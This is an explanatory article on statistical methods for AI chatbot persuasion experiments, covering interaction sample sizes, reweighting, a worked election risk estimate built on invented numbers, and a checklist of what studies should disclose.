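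Choosing the side at random shows what would happen if a campaign talked to everyone, including people who already agreed. If opinion is evenly divided, only half the conversations argue against the participant's view, so measuring the effect on opponents with the same precision takes twice as many people. A risk estimate needs this random choice, made separately within each group.

Randomising some of an AI's instructions while basing others on participants' prior views can make their effects hard to separate. The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues randomly assigned which candidate the AI promoted, but based its turnout instructions on whom the participant already supported. In the study's *Peer Review File*, Vargiu and Nai point out that the pro-Trump AI would promote Trump to a Harris supporter while discouraging that person from voting. If both efforts succeeded, Trump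 would lose the new supporter's vote. Randomising the turnout instruction as well would have let the researchers measure each effect separately.

### Why differences between groups need larger samples

An experiment large enough to measure a chatbot's average effect can be far too small to show that opponents and supporters react differently. Statistician Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), applies when the difference between two groups' effects (the interaction) is half the size of the average effect.

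Suppose N people take part, half opponents and half supporters, and half of each group has the persuasive conversation. The standard deviation of their final answers is σ.

1. The average effect compares two sets of N/2 people. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)), or 2σ/√N.
2. The difference between the groups' effects involves four sets of N/4 people. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)), or 4σ/√N, which is twice as large.
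3. If the difference is also half as big as the average effect, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

Suppose a chatbot moves opponents by 12.5 points and supporters by 7.5, and σ is 30. About 280 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 10 points. Detecting the 5-point difference between the groups with the same reliability takes about 4,500.

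A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such a difference. When it does detect one, the estimate will be more than three times too large on average, because an estimate has to be well above the true difference to reach statistical significance.

The multiple depends on how much the groups differ, as Gelman explains in his 2023 post of the same title. The last row below uses the same formula with a smaller gap.

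| Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters | Sample needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | The same |
| 15 points | 5 points | 4 times |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 16 times |
| 11 points | 9 points | 100 times |

Differences by prior belief may be fairly easy to detect. If half the participants in the British experiments were opponents, the gap between them and everyone else was larger than the average effect, and detecting it would take only about 2.6 times as many participants as detecting the average effect. Differences between parties are often small, so detecting them can require prohibitively large samples.

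Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common shortcut of concluding that two groups differ because the effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. If a chatbot moves opponents by 8 points and supporters by 5, each with a standard error of 3, only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 3 points with a standard error of 4.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

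Asking for opinions beforehand reduces the number of people these comparisons need. If it halves the standard error, the required sample falls from 4,500 people to about 1,100. If it also shrinks the difference by 20%, the required sample is about 1,800.

Another way to save money is to give every participant both the persuasive conversation and the control, in random order. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this works only if the first condition affects later answers equally in both orders, on average. Persuasion experiments on a single issue will usually violate that requirement. Suppose the persuasive conversation moves people by 10 points, and 8 of those points remain after the control. The measured effect is then 10 points among people who had the control first, but only 2 among people who had the persuasive conversation first. The average is 6,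 well below the true effect of 10.

Liu and Zhang also find that the usual statistical test often misses this problem. They still endorse such designs if researchers justify the assumption and report how much the result depends on it. With chatbots, using a different issue for each conversation would be safer.

### Reweighting a paid sample

People who take surveys for money don't have the same mix of opinions as an electorate. Reweighting corrects for this by counting some participants more than others. This matters when persuasion rates depend on prior opinion, for example if a chatbot converts 5% of opponents, 15% of undecided people and no supporters, who already agree.

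| Group | Share of sample | Share of electorate | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Undecided | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Supporters | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |

The chatbot converts 7.5% of the sample but would convert only 3.75% of the electorate, because the sample has too many undecided people. Weighting the sample to match the electorate corrects for this but makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 1,000 people provide about as much information as 727 would without them, by a standard approximation.

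Researchers can also weight by other traits if they measured those traits and know how common each is in the electorate. Lin and colleagues report in the *Peer Review File* that persuasive effects were consistently smaller among people more involved in politics and larger among people who trusted AI. Political involvement and trust in AI would both be good candidates for weighting, though reliable figures on the electorate's trust in AI may be hard to find.

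Weighting cannot make up for people who are missing from the sample. The median Prolific participant in the study by Jordan and colleagues had taken at least 30 surveys in the previous month, compared with two for the median member of a panel recruited by random sampling. A voter who never takes surveys may react differently from someone of the same age, party and opinion who takes one every day.

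Some evidence suggests that practised survey-takers aren't especially easy to influence. Across the six experiments by Jordan and colleagues, the average effect among people asked only once, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.12 on Prolific and 0.13 in the randomly recruited panel. But those participants only had to read a few sentences. Willingness to argue with a chatbot may matter more when the treatment is a conversation, and Lin and colleagues accept that people who sign up for AI studies may show larger effects.

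Nor can reweighting show how people would react if nobody paid them to listen and a rival campaign was answering back.

### A worked risk estimate

All the numbers in this example are invented. A campaign wants to use a chatbot to win over a million voters. The experiment supplies the conversion rates, and the campaign has estimated what share of each group would talk to the chatbot if invited. A follow-up survey found that 40% of the effect persists. For each group:

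lasting converts = voters × share who would talk × conversion rate × persistence

| Group | Voters | Conversion rate | Converts if everyone talked | Share who would talk | Converts among those who talk | Lasting converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 450,000 | 5% | 22,500 | 1% | 225 | 90 |
| Undecided | 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 | 0.5% | 75 | 30 |
| Supporters | 450,000 | 0% | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
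| Total | 1,000,000 | | 37,500 | | 300 | 120 |

Someone who applied the survey result to the whole electorate would expect 37,500 converts. The full calculation gives 120, about 300 times fewer. Fading accounts for a factor of 2.5 and limited exposure for a factor of 125.

Working group by group matters even after allowing for exposure. In total, 14,000 people would talk to the chatbot, and the average conversion rate across the electorate is 3.75%. Multiplying these two figures together and then by 40% gives 210 lasting converts instead of 120. This is too high because 9,000 of the 14,000 are supporters, whom the chatbot can't convert.

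Talking to supporters could still gain or lose votes, despite the zero for that group. If the conversation raised their turnout by 2 percentage points, the campaign would gain another 180 votes, or 72 if that effect faded at the same rate. If it put off 1% of them instead, the campaign would lose 90 supporters, and 36 of those losses would last.

Doubling the exposure, the conversion rates or the persistence would double the result, so none of them matters more in the formula itself. They differ in how far they could plausibly vary:

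| Change to the example | Lasting converts |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Conversion rates half or twice as high | 60 or 240 |
| Persistence of 15% or 60% | 45 or 180 |
| Exposure a tenth or ten times as high | 12 or 1,200 |
| 20% of undecided people talk, others as before | 1,290 |
| Half of every group talks | 7,500 |

Exposure affects the estimate most because it is both tiny and poorly known. The fifth row resembles a world where undecided voters ask a chatbot for advice instead of waiting for a campaign to text them. The chatbot is no more persuasive there, but it persuades ten times as many people because more of them are exposed to it.

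If talking politics with a chatbot became routine, conversion and persistence would become the main uncertainties, because once half of every group talks, exposure can at most double. Frequent conversations might also renew the effect before it faded, and with no fading the 7,500 figure would rise to 18,750. A persuasion score that matters little today could then matter a great deal, though rival campaigns would presumably use chatbots too.

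### False precision and unknown reach

The estimate of 120 looks far more exact than it is, because it comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. If the table's ranges for conversion, persistence and exposure are each 95% intervals, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result could be anywhere from about 7 to 1,100. The real uncertainty may be wider still, since the experts consulted for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* differed by a factor of 60 on how much of an advert's effect survives outside a survey.

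But leaving exposure out doesn't remove the uncertainty. Treating the survey figure of 37,500 as the risk assumes that everyone talks to the AI and that the persuasive effect never fades, which is far less plausible than any value in the range from 7 to 1,100. That range at least shows that the threat is probably modest for now. It also shows what to study next, since exposure accounts for about 85% of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale.

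A developer testing a model before release can't know how many people it will reach. That depends on who uses the model, what they use it for and whether voters respond. A single risk score would therefore rest largely on guesswork, and a developer who wanted a low score could assume a low reach.

The developer can avoid this by publishing the two parts separately. One part is the effect on people who have the conversation, including each group's conversion rate and how long the effect lasts. An experiment can measure this before release. The other part is a set of assumptions about exposure, which outsiders can replace with their own and the developer can update once people are using the model.

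Evaluators can also work backwards from the number of converts that would matter. If 2,000 lasting converts could swing an election, exposure would have to be about 17 times as high as in the example to produce them, with 17% of opponents and 8% of undecided people talking to the chatbot. Those rates are far above the rate of about 1% at which voters now respond to campaign chatbots. Evaluators can make this comparison, and notice if the response rate starts to rise, without predicting the model's reach.

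### What to disclose

Outsiders can redo these calculations only if the researchers publish enough detail. In the *Peer Review File*, an anonymous referee asked Lin and colleagues for the number of people in each combination of party and condition, a diagram showing where participants dropped out, and clear labels on exploratory analyses. Some of this can't be reconstructed later. Of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions, 151 didn't finish the study, and the researchers couldn't tell when those people left because their software saved only complete conversations.

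A report on an AI persuasion evaluation should disclose:

- the questions participants answered beforehand, including any on firmness, and the cutoffs between opponents, undecided people and supporters
- how the researchers chose the chatbot's side, its full instructions and what the control group did
- the number of people in each group and condition, and how many left at each stage
- the effect in each group with its margin of error, both on the original scale and as a share of people who changed sides
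- the timing of any follow-up, how many people returned and how much of the effect persisted
- the results with and without reweighting, and the source of the population figures
- the exposure assumptions for each group, with a range and the evidence for it
- which analyses the researchers planned in advance, along with the code and anonymised data
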